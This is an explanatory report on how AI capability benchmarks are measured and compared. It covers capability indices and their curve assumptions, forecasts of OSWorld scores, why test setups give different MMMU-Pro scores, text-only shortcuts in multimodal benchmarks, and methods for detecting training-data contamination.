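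Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of trend by fitting each to early data and measuring its error on later releases. For three measures (the ECI, an index of maths tests, and the length of coding task that models can complete), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the comparison doesn't establish a growth rate. A fourth measure, based on the unusual machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. None of the four tests vision, and the three that sped up are concentrated in maths and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

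### Do all benchmarks share one curve?

The index assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape once it is shifted and stretched. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that nothing guarantees this. A higher score shows that one model did better than another, but the size of the difference in ability depends on the assumed curve. With the logistic curve, a rise from 10% to 20% must count as the same gain in ability as a rise from 80% to 90%, whether the benchmark tests chess puzzles, science questions or office tasks.

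New benchmarks keep replacing old ones, so a faster rise in scores could come from faster progress or from new tests that cover a narrower range of difficulty. The fit can separate these explanations if, as assumed, all the curves share one shape. If the shapes differ in unknown ways, any stretching of the scale that keeps the models in the same order could fit equally well, and the data would show how the models rank but not how fast they are improving.

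Curves start at different scores because chance levels vary, but the formula in the Rosetta Stone paper starts every curve at 0. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, and it can be fixed. For its WeirdML index, Epoch AI first corrects the scores for guessing and for the ceiling.

Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the line 86.8%. When they dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, close to the original 0.55. So the trend doesn't depend on one particular curve or a few benchmarks. But every trial still assumed that all the benchmarks share a common shape, which Lewis doubts.

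Lewis accepts that a different common curve would not change the broad picture, since ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. The sharper disagreement is over the apparent acceleration in 2024. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, and many test the maths, coding and multi-step reasoning at which reasoning models excel. Lewis suggests that the index may partly have tilted towards these models' strengths, but calls the evidence far from conclusive. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits this suggestion, but it also fits Epoch AI's explanation that recent training hasn't targeted tasks with five attempts and no tools.

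The objection applies less to a forecast for a single benchmark. Such a forecast requires that benchmark's curve to be roughly S-shaped and progress to continue at a similar pace, but it doesn't require a gain on one test to equal a gain on another.

### Do multimodal tests fit one ability scale?

Most of the 38 benchmarks in the Rosetta Stone paper use text alone. The exceptions include OSWorld, Video-MME, the Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT), and GeoBench, in which models work out where a photo was taken. MMMU, MathVista and CharXiv aren't on the list, so the index provides little direct evidence about the tests that developers have used most to advertise their models' vision abilities.

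For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number explained 81% of the variation on average. GeoBench was a clear exception. Google's Gemini models did better on it than their general capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, beat its prediction on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues take these differences as weak evidence that the two developers concentrate on different skills. They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that a second number helps explain benchmark scores. He called it "Claudiness" because it is high for models that are strong at coding and poor at vision and maths.

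*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four abilities for each model and includes groups of people as test-takers. The puzzles of ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT formed a separate axis from scientific knowledge, long tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-axis model predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. Some of that advantage probably comes from the human groups, because most people score almost perfectly on the puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

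Only 6% of the possible scores exist, so the four axes depend on assumptions about which groups of people are better and which models should improve on their predecessors. Without those assumptions, repeated runs settled on different axes. Even with them, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently. In the majority of runs, the best models in August 2026 had probably passed the average person on the puzzle axis and would match a domain expert by spring 2027. In the other four, they were still below the average person. The single scale can still be useful for comparing models in general, but a prediction for a visual benchmark based on overall capability can be far off for a particular developer. Ho and colleagues themselves suggest that extrapolating from the benchmark's own scores may work better in such cases.

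### Forecasts and what happened

A benchmark's own scores are a poor basis for a forecast while they are still near the bottom. If the top score on a test with no chance level rises from 5% to 10% in a year, a straight line in log-odds reaches 50% about three years later. But if each score is off by one point, the wait could be about two years (true scores of 4% and 11%) or more than five (6% and 9%). In the fit by Ho and colleagues, the same problem makes new benchmarks look harder than they are, because few models have yet scored well on them.

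OSWorld had left that stage when the AI 2025 survey asked people to predict its top score at the end of 2025. The survey collected forecasts from 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The top score at the time was 24.5%, and the median forecast was 60%. The actual score was 72.6%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which had first reported 66.3%.

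The forecast's accuracy depends heavily on which result counts as the outcome. The 72.6% matches Agent S3's run with ten attempts per task, while the best model working alone in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 62.9%, three points above the median forecast. Respondents could also give 80% confidence ranges, and Epoch AI found that 86% of these contained the answer.

The S-curve would have helped a forecaster who had only two scores. OSWorld's top score was about 12% at its launch in April 2024 and 24.5% when the survey opened. Extending those scores as a straight line in percentage points gives 46% for the end of 2025, while extending them in log-odds gives 59%, almost the same as the median forecast. Both estimates are too low, but the log-odds estimate is much closer to the actual score.

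A later forecast came closer to the 72.6%. In mid-June 2025, the median of 11 forecasters was 72.3% on *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. The middle half of their combined forecast ran from 62.9% to 82.3%. They had six more months of results to work from, and the near-perfect match was partly luck. The test's maintainers were also about to rebuild it.

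The respondents who expected slow progress on OSWorld often argued that it depends on visual skills, which are difficult for language models. Epoch AI considers that argument overstated, because a model can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. A forecast for a multimodal benchmark can be wrong because the tasks need less vision than they appear to.

Forecasters can also expect too much once a benchmark is on the steep part of its curve. The top score on SWE-bench Verified was already about 72% during the survey, and some respondents reasoned that it would soon reach a ceiling of around 90%. The median forecast was 88%, but the actual top score was 80.9%. Faulty tasks probably don't explain the shortfall, since separate analyses estimated that they make up only 5% to 10% of the benchmark.

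## Why does the same model get different scores on the same benchmark?

Three testers have published MMMU-Pro scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026. Vals AI got 88.2%. Artificial Analysis' results page, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, lists 82%. Google DeepMind's model card from the release, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), lists 80.5%.

These scores differ by up to 7.7 points. Losing 7.7 points on Vals AI's leaderboard would move Gemini 3.1 Pro from 10th place to 43rd, next to o3, which is ten months older. The scores come from the same model run with different test setups, meaning everything about a run except the model: the prompt, the number of answer options, the tools, the reasoning effort and the grading.

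### Four options, ten options and screenshots

Most of the difference comes from the form of the questions. Vals AI gives the model four options per question, while Artificial Analysis gives it ten, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Google probably used the official score, which is the average of the ten-option form and the vision-only form, where questions are shown as screenshots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), which covers a related model from the same month, describes that average.

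If Google's ten-option score was also about 82%, the vision-only score must have been about 79% to give an average of 80.5%. Moving the question into a picture would then have lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by about 3 points. Yue and colleagues found drops of 4.3 points for GPT-4o and 14 for LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open model from 2024.

Lucky guesses explain only about 1 point of the drop from 88.2% to 82%, since the scores corrected for guessing are 84% and 79%. The extra options also make it harder to eliminate wrong answers, and the two testers' procedures differ in other ways.

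The same shift appears for other models on Google's card:

| Model | Vals AI, four options | Google's model card | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2% | 80.5% | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5% | 81.0% | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.7% | 79.5% | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 73.9% | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% | 74.5% | 9.1 |

Every difference is larger than the 4.6 points between the best and worst of these five models on Vals AI's leaderboard. Gemini 3.1 Pro is ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in one column and behind it in the other, and the two Claude models also swap places. These reversals involve gaps of less than a point, so chance could produce them.

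### Prompts, limits and reading the answer

The prompt can change a model's score. Yue and colleagues ran each model with two prompts, one asking for the answer directly and one for step-by-step reasoning, and reported the higher score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7% on the ten-option form with the direct prompt and 55.0% with reasoning. Reasoning added 14.5 points to GPT-4o's score in technology and engineering but only 1.6 in art and design, where LLaVA-OneVision-72B lost 17 points with reasoning. Some weaker models also lost points because they stopped following the answer format when asked to explain their reasoning. The wording of the prompt probably matters less for current models that reason at length by default.

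Long reasoning creates a different problem, because a reply that reaches the token limit ends before the answer. Vals AI allows 8,192 output tokens by default and 16,384 for thinking models. Artificial Analysis allows each reasoning model its developer's maximum, which is 64,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Vals AI's leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averages about 11,100 tokens per question. If most of those are output, some of its replies probably hit the limit.

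The testers also use different settings for temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Vals AI says it uses 0 for every model on MMMU-Pro, but its *Gemini 3 Pro (11/25)* lists 1 for that model. Artificial Analysis uses 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends something else, and Google uses its default.

Reasoning effort is harder to match because companies name their settings differently. Google's card compares Gemini on "High" with Claude on "Max" and GPT-5.2 on "xhigh". Some published results for Gemini 3.1 Pro omit the setting, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

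Testers also differ in how they find the chosen letter in a reply. Artificial Analysis first looks for the word "Answer" followed by a letter. If that fails, it tries eight looser patterns in turn and takes the last match. One of them accepts any capital letter before a full stop, so a reply that breaks off after "DNA." could count as a choice of option A. Such errors should be rare and add little more than random guessing would. Overly strict rules can do more damage because they mark correct answers wrong. Vals AI had to loosen its own rule because some models put formatting marks around the answer.

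### When does a score reflect a failed run?

The clearest case is Qwen 3.5 Plus, which scored 22.8% at Vals AI, below chance. If it was about as good as the smaller Qwen 3.5 Flash (81.9%) and every lost reply counted as wrong, roughly 72% of its replies must have been lost.

The leaderboard shows that Qwen 3.5 Plus used about 7,550 tokens per question, so it wasn't returning empty replies. That average is just under the 8,192-token default limit, which would fit a run in which most replies were cut off before the answer. But Qwen 3.5 Flash used slightly more tokens and did well, so a limit could explain the result only if it applied to Plus and not to Flash. A fault in reading the answers is also possible.

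Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking scored 46.1%, far enough above chance that a comparison with guessing would not reveal a problem. But it scored 33 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same model generation, and 10 points below GPT-4o Mini, a cheap model from 2024. Grok 4.5 scored 61.8%, while the earlier Grok 4.3 scored 83.1%. Grok 4.5 also took almost 12 minutes per question, the longest on the leaderboard, which suggests that some requests may have timed out. Neither result proves that a run failed, but both models need a rerun before anyone uses these scores to judge them.

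Small failures are more troublesome because they are easy to miss. If Claude Fable 5.1 lost 3% of its replies at random, its score would fall from 90.6% to 87.9% and its rank from first to twelfth.

Testers handle failures differently. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times, reviews the questions that still fail, and withholds results affected by persistent failures. Google left out GPT-5.2's result on a set of programming contests because of repeated timeouts, and Claude Opus 4.6's results on two science and maths olympiads because the replies were empty. Graders can also fail correct answers. Artificial Analysis found that correct but slow code was failing SciCode, a scientific programming test, because of its 60-second limit, so it raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the results.

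### Which human baseline belongs to which test?

Stanford HAI's chart of Vals AI's MMMU-Pro scores is wrongly headed "MMMU: accuracy" and has a line at 88.6%, the best students' score on the original MMMU. The line happens to be in the right place because Yue and colleagues also estimated 88.6% for the best group on the four-option form of MMMU-Pro, which is the right comparison for Vals AI's scores. Their more familiar estimate of 85.4% applies to the ten-option and vision-only forms. Compared with 85.4%, Gemini 3 Pro appears to have overtaken the best group in November 2025, but it was still a point short of 88.6%. Claude Fable 5 was above that line in June 2026, with 89.3%.

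In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro could truthfully be described as nearly matching the best students or as scoring slightly below average ones, depending on which score was used. With four answer options, it scored 88.2%, against 88.6% for the best group. With ten options, it scored 82%, behind the best group (85.4%) but ahead of the middle group (80.8%). Its official average of 80.5% was just below the middle group.

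The human figures are also less certain than the model scores, because Yue and colleagues estimated them from the students' earlier MMMU answers. Where a student had shown no working, the researchers substituted a random choice from the longer list of options. They also assumed that people would do equally well when the question appeared in a screenshot. A lead of a point or two therefore can't establish that models have overtaken people. By November 2026, the best ten-option scores at Artificial Analysis were 89%, a firmer lead over the human estimate of 85.4%.

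### Tools and harnesses

Access to tools can change scores even more. Cropping and code tools added 53 points to Claude Opus 5's score on Chartography and 44 to Claude Fable 5.1's, so a chart-reading score is almost useless without a note of which tools the model used.

Tools don't help every model equally, so they can change the ranking. Google's card gives scores on Humanity's Last Exam with and without web search and code:

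| Model | No tools | Search and code | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 45.5% | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.2% | 49.0% | 15.8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads without tools, but when models can use them, Claude Opus 4.6 leads and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rises from last place to third. The tools may not be equivalent, since each company builds its own. Google blocks websites that might contain the exam's answers, and blocking fewer of them would make the test easier.

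The software around a model, called a harness, affects scores most in tasks with many steps. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a text-only test of command-line tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% with a shared harness and 77.3% with OpenAI's own. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.5% with the shared harness, 3.8 points above GPT-5.3-Codex's score with that harness but 8.8 points below its score with OpenAI's.

The harness also determines which model leads on ARC-AGI-3. With the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. Astra scores 100% with the adapted harness, so it leads if that score counts.

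People can reasonably disagree about which GPT-6.2 Astra score is right. The standard score is better for comparing models because developers can't tune the harness to their own products. But the shared harness determines what a model can keep from earlier moves, which may suit one company's training methods better than another's. The adapted score of 100% is better evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with good software around it, but it doesn't show that the model beats rivals whose developers haven't had the same chance to adapt the setup.

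### Are companies' own scores too high?

Stanford HAI assumes that the results companies report are accurate, but it notes cases in which independent testers got lower scores. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis got lower scores than Google on some benchmarks and a higher score on another. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Google reports 94.3% and Artificial Analysis 94.1%. On the telecom part of τ²-Bench, which simulates customer support, Google reports 99.3% and Artificial Analysis 95.6%. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Google reports 44.4% and Artificial Analysis 47.0%.

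Grading might explain the last of these differences. Many answers on the exam are free text, so another language model decides whether they match the key. Artificial Analysis replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Luna as its judge in August 2026, and a new judge can change scores even if the answers stay the same.

Google also published an MMMU-Pro score for Gemini 3.1 Pro that was half a point below its predecessor's, although Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) ranked the new model above the old one at launch. Google's decision to publish the lower score suggests that companies don't simply inflate every number. The larger risk is that they choose the tests, tools and settings. A company's comparison table may also combine several testers' work. According to Google's notes on Gemini 3 Deep Think, scores for rival models come from their makers unless stated otherwise.

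### Trend lines that join different tests

A chart that mixes sources can overstate progress. GPT-4o's official MMMU-Pro score in 2024 was about 52%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.6% at Vals AI in September 2026, a difference of about 39 points. Vals AI's own results for the two models are 27 points apart, so about 12 points of the apparent gain come from switching to its four-option form.

Mixing scores from different evaluators can also hide progress. Adding Artificial Analysis's latest scores to the end of Vals AI's series makes the record appear to fall from 90.6% to 89%. But on Artificial Analysis's ten-option test, the top score rose from 82% to 89% between February and November 2026, cutting wrong answers by more than a third. On Vals AI's four-option test, the top model's wrong answers fell by only about a fifth between February and September. Top scores on the ten-option test were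 still clearly rising after the four-option record had nearly stopped moving.

Many score series end when evaluators or developers drop a test. Vals AI has stopped running MMMU-Pro on new models, and Artificial Analysis has retired the text benchmarks MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025. Developers usually don't explain why they drop a test. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) looked for published scores from four leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and found none on the older text tests MMLU and MATH-500. The Indian model Sarvam-105B had published scores of 90.6% and 98.6%, respectively. A table of reported scores from current models would therefore put Sarvam-105B first on both tests, although it trails the leaders by 15 points on GPQA Diamond.

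Agarwal and Jain point out that a score may be missing because the developer didn't run the test, kept the result private, left it out for strategic reasons, or considered the test irrelevant. Outsiders can't tell which, so a flat line at the end of a chart may show only that nobody published a newer result.

### What has to stay fixed?

Comparing scores fairly over time requires the same questions in the same form, the same rules on tool use, the same number of attempts and the same grading. If the grading method changes, old replies need to be graded again. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis regraded all models on the physics benchmark CritPt v2 after its authors improved the grader.

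Keeping every number constant can be a mistake, though. A limit of 16,384 tokens may have been generous for o1 and too tight for a model that reasons for longer. It is better to fix the rule, such as a limit high enough for almost every reply to finish, and to publish how many replies had no readable answer. Reasoning effort also needs a stated rule. A series can use each model's highest setting or a fixed budget per question, but it shouldn't switch between them.

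When a tester has to change the setup, running several older models under both versions shows how far scores move. One model isn't enough because the shift varies by model. The difference between Vals AI's scores and those on Google's card ranged from 6.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 10 for Claude Opus 4.6. Subtracting the same amount from every score would leave errors as large as the gaps between the leading models.

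## How much of a score comes from looking at the image?

Using the same test setup for every model makes scores comparable, but it doesn't show how a model got them. Without the images, models score almost nothing on some benchmarks, but on others, including MMMU-Pro, recent models correctly answer nearly half the questions.

A question's wording can sometimes reveal the answer. People seldom ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" unless there is one, so "yes" is usually right. General knowledge can also be enough. One MMMU question shows a cartoon about the Grange and asks which group supported the Grange most strongly. Llama 3 70B, which takes only text, identified the Grange as a farmers' organisation and chose "Western farmers". The answer options can help too. Another MMMU question asks for the labelled stages of an infection by a bacteriophage, a virus that attacks bacteria, and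 only one option lists the stages in the order they happen.

The text-only score measures how well models can do using these shortcuts. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes a more detailed test with four versions of each item: complete, without the question, without the image, and with the options alone. If models often pick the right answer from the options alone, the wrong options are too easy to spot.

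### Language bias in VQA

Even before chatbots, a model could do well on the first version of VQA, a benchmark of short questions about everyday photos, by learning which answers were common. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. Part of this bias arose because people wrote the questions while looking at the photos, so they tended to ask about things that were there.

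Goyal and colleagues trained a model on the questions alone, and it scored 48.2%. A similar model that also received the photos scored 54.4%, so the photos added only about six points.

To make answers depend more on the photos, "Making the V in VQA Matter" sought a second photo for every question. Workers saw 24 photos similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. A model that ignores the photos gives the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong. Workers found no suitable photo for 22% of the questions, because some answers, such as the color of a banana, rarely vary.

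The resulting dataset, VQA v2 (2017), reduced the bias but did not remove it. After training on the new data, the question-only model scored 43.0%, and the model given both questions and photos scored 51.6%. In the training set, "2" was still the answer to 27% of the "how many" questions, according to *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019).

### How MMMU became MMMU-Pro

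Yue and colleagues tried to close the same kind of shortcut in MMMU. They gave four open text-only models each question ten times, without the images, and dropped any question that at least three of the models answered correctly more than five times. They then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 per subject.

GPT-4o then proposed the extra wrong answers, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and experts checked the results in two rounds. The experts also removed 70 questions that had no clear connection to their image, leaving 1,730.

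Finally, annotators made the vision-only form by displaying each question with its figure on a screen and taking a screenshot or photo of it, varying the fonts, text sizes and backgrounds. Scores fell at every step:

| Form of the test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLaVA-OneVision-72B | Best student group, estimated for MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU validation set | 69.1% | 68.3% | 56.8% | 88.6% |
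| Filtered questions, four options | 64.7% | 63.7% | 52.3% | 88.6% |
| Filtered questions, ten options | 54.0% | 55.0% | 38.0% | 85.4% |
| Ten options, vision-only | 49.7% | 48.0% | 24.0% | 85.4% |

Each of the three models scored about 4.5 points lower after filtering. The students' scores hardly changed, which suggests that the filter didn't simply remove the questions that everyone found easy.

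The extra options lowered scores more, by 9 to 14 points, but mainly because they made it harder to guess or eliminate answers, not because they required models to look at the image. The screenshots did test vision, including more than the ability to read. LLaVA-OneVision-72B transcribed their text almost as accurately as GPT-4o (88% against 92%) but lost far more points. The vision-only form still leaves the old shortcuts in place, because a model that can read the screenshot gets the same wording and options.

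Most of the gap between MMMU and MMMU-Pro scores has since closed. GPT-4o's official MMMU-Pro score was about 17 points below its MMMU score. By August 2026, the best scores that Agarwal and Jain found were 88.8% on MMMU and 84.6% on MMMU-Pro, both from GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap of about 4 points. The MMMU-Pro score came from a run with tools, so the gap without them may be wider.

### What models score without the images

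The filter depended on what four text-only models could answer in 2024, and newer models know more. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave three recent models the MMMU-Pro questions with four options and no images:

| Model | Without images | With images, as Asadi and colleagues report it | With images and four options, Vals AI | With images, on the 428 questions that no model solved without them |
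|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 81.3% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 83.2% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 72.8% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so all three models did far better than chance. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 6 points on Vals AI's test but scored 5 points lower without images. This suggests that better use of text shortcuts didn't cause the improvement, unless Gemini 3 Pro more often replied that it had no image.

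The scores with images in the second column may not be comparable to the scores without them. Gemini 3 Pro's 81.0% matches the figure on Google's model card, which probably comes from the harder official test. If so, Asadi and colleagues compared scores on four-option questions without images to scores on ten-option questions with images, and overstated how much of the score models keep when the images are removed.

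Scores without the image also depend on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues didn't tell the models that the image was missing, and the models often described one anyway. When they told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects and better in 5. They suspect that a model behaving as if it can see uses patterns that it doesn't use when guessing, but they didn't test this.

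Researchers trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model could learn patterns in the questions from hundreds of thousands of examples, which the radiologists didn't have, so the result is stronger evidence of those patterns than of medical skill.

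Asadi and colleagues also made a "clean" MMMU-Pro by removing every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without images. This left only 428 of the 1,730 questions, but much of the loss comes from luck. If three models each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³), compared with the actual 75%. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, found the same problem with five models on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images. At least one model was right without the image on 74% of the questions, compared with 71% expected from random guessing.

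### Benchmarks that need the image

Without images, the five models in the study by Ahmed and colleagues averaged 12% on DocVQA, against 89% with them. The averages were 9% and 84% on TextVQA, which asks about text in everyday photos, and 34% and 88% on InfoVQA, which asks about infographics. The models may have done better without images on InfoVQA because they already knew some of the statistics. The researchers capped most replies at 128 tokens, which is too short for questions that require reasoning, and the models averaged 10% on MMMU-Pro even with images. Only the results on short lookup questions are therefore reliable.

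*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) varied the questions while keeping the images fixed. It used 540 images from 21 public benchmarks, covering tasks such as reading text, interpreting charts and judging where objects are. Each image kept its original question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new ones. Three drew on the original question or on simpler questions about the image. Gemini wrote the fourth from the image alone, so the question's wording couldn't carry over hints from the original.

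Eleven models answered all five questions with the image, and six smaller open models also answered without it. On the original questions, those six scored 40% to 69% with the image and 5% to 9% without it, a loss of 34 to 61 points, so almost all of their score depended on the image.

This is consistent with the MMMU-Pro result. Singla and colleagues asked for free-form answers, which leave no options to eliminate, and many of their questions are about details of a particular picture. Their six models are also much weaker than GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro and probably have less knowledge. The leading commercial models, which they didn't test without images, might keep more of their scores.

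Every model scored lowest on the questions written from the image alone. Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% on the original questions to 10.0%, and Qwen3.5-9B from 69.3% to 42.0%. Scores fell mainly because the new questions were harder and some came with bad answers. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers that Gemini had written for them. Losing textual hints explains little of the drop, because the run without images had already shown that hints helped little on the original questions.

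Models were also tested without images on several other 2026 benchmarks. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test modelled on MMMU, Gemini 3 Flash scored 45.2% with images and 20.4% without. Without the images or videos, GPT-6 Astra passed only 4 of the 522 tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) on all three attempts. On the 960 questions of *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored between 57% and 94% with the image, but between 49% and 60% without it. Scores varied much more with the image, so most of the difference between weak and strong models came from how well they used it.

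### A higher score with the same vision

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions with typed answers, so that lucky guesses hardly matter. The older model can answer 300 questions from the text alone. By using the images, it also answers half of the other 700, for a total of 650, or 65%. The newer model knows more and can answer 500 from the text alone. Its vision is no better, so it also answers half of the other 500, for a total of 750, or 75%. The score has risen by 10 points although vision has not improved.

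The correction for guessing also works here, with the text-only score *t* in place of the chance level. If *s* is the total score, the share *v* of the remaining questions that a model solves with the image is

v = (s − t) / (1 − t)

This gives 0.5 for both models.

Simpler comparisons would mislead here. The difference between the scores with and without images shrinks from 35 points to 25, which could suggest that the newer model's vision got worse. The share of the score that remains without images rises from 46% to 67%, which could suggest that the newer model looked at the images less. The share also includes lucky guesses, as *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) shows with a small model. Without images, that model kept 83% of its score on BLINK, a set of visual perception questions, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a visual maths test. With the chance level subtracted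 from both scores, it kept 27% on BLINK and 66% on MathVerse.

With Vals AI's four-option scores for MMMU-Pro, the formula gives *v* = 63% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 68% for GPT-5.1 and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. These are within about five points of what the models scored on the 428 questions that none of them could solve without images. The scores Asadi and colleagues report give 37%, 54% and 66%, which fit much worse. This is another sign that those scores come from a different form of the test. With either set of scores, the newest model, Gemini 3 Pro, benefits most from the images.

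The formula can understate how much a model uses the image, because it assumes the image contributed nothing to any question the model can answer from the text. A model that knows who supported the Grange may still study the cartoon when it has it, and might have found the answer there without that knowledge. The text-only score shows how many points a model can get without the image, but not how many it got without looking when the image was there. Asadi and colleagues accept this and don't claim that models never use images.

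A more direct test is to change the image so that the correct answer changes, and see whether the model's answer changes as well. VQA v2 does this with paired photos, and the same method can expose memorised answers.

### Has the model seen the test before?

Contamination, the presence of benchmark items or close copies in the training data, can also let a model answer without looking at the image. The model may have trained on the picture alone, the question text alone, or both together with the answer.

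When training data are public, researchers can search them for copies of benchmark images. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) compared several training sets with the images of 66 benchmarks, using software that turns each picture into a list of numbers so that near-identical pictures get similar lists. In three widely used open sets, 2.15% to 3.05% of the images also appeared in benchmarks, compared with 1.02% in the paper's own set, also called FineVision.

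Published overlap rates can look contradictory because some are percentages of the training data and others are percentages of the benchmark. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) found that only 0.19% of its training documents overlapped with any of 62 evaluations. But 0.19% of a set of 24 million examples would be about 46,000, four times the number of questions in MMMU. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) reports that in the worst case 84% of a benchmark's images had a close match in a training set, and that for 33% the matching caption also revealed the answer.

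Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models, so they have to look for signs of memorisation in the models' behaviour. In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) shuffled the answer options, reasoning that a model that has memorised a question will score lower when the right answer moves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5.3 points on training questions from ScienceQA, a school science benchmark, and 2.4 on its test questions. These drops are at best suggestive of memorisation, because a model can be sensitive to the order of options for other reasons.

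Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, changed the pictures instead. In one, an image generator redrew a speed limit sign so that the right answer became 45 rather than 35, and left the rest of the scene much the same. To check the method, they trained two open models on the test questions themselves and compared them with clean copies:

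| Model | Original questions | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, after three passes over the test | 54.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after three passes over the test | 99.0% | 56.0% |

The clean models did better on the altered images, which were often clearer, while the contaminated ones did much worse. The method works only for questions that can't be answered without the image, and nobody has yet used it to determine whether a leading commercial model is contaminated. Park and colleagues also checked whether a rise in the text-only score reveals contamination. It usually did, but one heavily contaminated version of LLaVA scored 8.7% without images, compared with 19.4% for the clean model.

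Contamination can therefore add 37 points to a score, but only when a model trains on little except the test. In a more realistic trial, Park and colleagues mixed the questions of a benchmark called RealWorldQA into 665,000 other training examples and trained a model on the mix for one pass. Its score on the original questions didn't rise (51.8%, against 52.1% for the clean model), although a small drop on the altered images still revealed the leak. Song and colleagues added 1,340 ScienceQA test questions to LLaVA's training data, and its score on them rose by about 9 points. When Wiedmann and colleagues removed training images that also appeared in the benchmarks and retrained a small model, its average over 11 benchmarks fell by 2.7 to 3.7 points with the three older training sets and by 1.6 with FineVision. Some of that drop may come from losing useful training pictures, since the training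 data can ask different questions about the same images.

Builders of new tests can reduce the risk that models saw the images in training by using pictures that have never been online. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) took 29% of the images in PoVisLE, a benchmark of Polish language and culture, from annotators' private collections (*Jako Tako or Fluent?*). They also rewrote or removed questions that models could answer without the image. *MMBench-Live* (2026) keeps changing so that older training data can't cover it.

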